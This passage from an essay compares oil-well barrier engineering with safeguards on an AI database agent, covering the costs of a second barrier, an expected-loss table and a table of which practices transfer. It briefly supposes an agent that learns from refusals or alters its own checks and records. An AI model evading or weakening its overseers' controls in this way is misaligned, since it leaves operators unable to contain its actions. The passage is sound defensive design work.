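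Their argument also concerns disasters that kill at least 10,000 people, and a company that protects its customers' data is not making such a disaster more likely. But the temptation they identify is real. After a year without a leak, the company may decide that its barriers are good enough to give the agent access to payments as well. It should base that decision on what the agent could then do if both barriers failed.

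### What a second barrier costs

Safety margins have drawbacks in both drilling and software. According to Holand, heavier mud generally slows drilling, while an extra string of casing costs money and may prevent the well from reaching its target. The commenter with experience of cloud systems says that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement in software requires far greater trade-offs than the last. These include leaving out features, making changes more slowly and monitoring more closely.

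For the database agent, delay is probably the smallest drawback. A second check that takes three seconds on each of 500 commands would add 25 minutes to a night's work. Waiting for people takes much longer. If 20 commands a night each waited ten minutes for approval, the agent would lose more than three hours.

The loss of usefulness is harder to measure. If the company replaces the agent's shell with a short list of approved operations, the agent can no longer fix a problem that nobody foresaw. That ability may be the main reason the company wanted an agent.

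A rough calculation can show whether a second barrier is worth its price. In the earlier invented example, one barrier alone would let data out about once every ten years. Suppose each leak costs $5 million:

| Protection | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| One barrier | $500,000 |
| Two barriers, with a tenth of failures from common causes | $54,000 |
| Two barriers that always fail together | $500,000 |

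In the middle case, the second barrier is worth up to about $446,000 a year. In the last case it is worth nothing, and may do harm if having two barriers makes the company less careful. This false confidence is the drawback most likely to go unnoticed. The company can reduce the risk by reporting each barrier's latest test results instead of the number of barriers.

A second barrier will often cost more than it saves when the company can reverse the harm, which is a good reason to keep the single-barrier exception.

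### Which parts of the discipline transfer

| Part of well engineering | Does it transfer? | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Counting complete boundaries instead of layers | As it stands | A partial safeguard leaves a route open in software too |
| Writing pass criteria before the test | As it stands | People who want to continue explain away bad results in any field |
| Testing before use and after every change | As it stands | Configuration mistakes are common and often invisible |
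| Deciding in advance who stops and restarts work | As it stands | The decision is hardest to make well during an incident |
| Independence | With changes | Also check for shared models, shared information and anything the agent itself can alter |
| Design load | With changes | Define it by model, access and run time, and qualify the barriers again for each new model |
| Testing above the working load | With changes | Give testers more knowledge and time than the agent will have |
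| Acceptable leak rate | With changes | State the number of attempts and allow for an agent that learns from refusals |
| Monitoring barrier status | With changes | Use records that the agent can't reach |
| The exception for a single barrier | With changes | Base it on whether the company can reverse the harm |
| A physical upper limit on the load | No | Nothing comparable limits a future model's abilities |
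| Treating the control of pressure as a barrier | No | Nobody can calculate a margin for a model's training as a crew can for mud |
| Inferring that a barrier that passes a hard test will pass easier ones | No | Software can block a complicated attempt and allow a simple one |
| Failure rates from past wells | No | They describe different equipment under a different kind of load |
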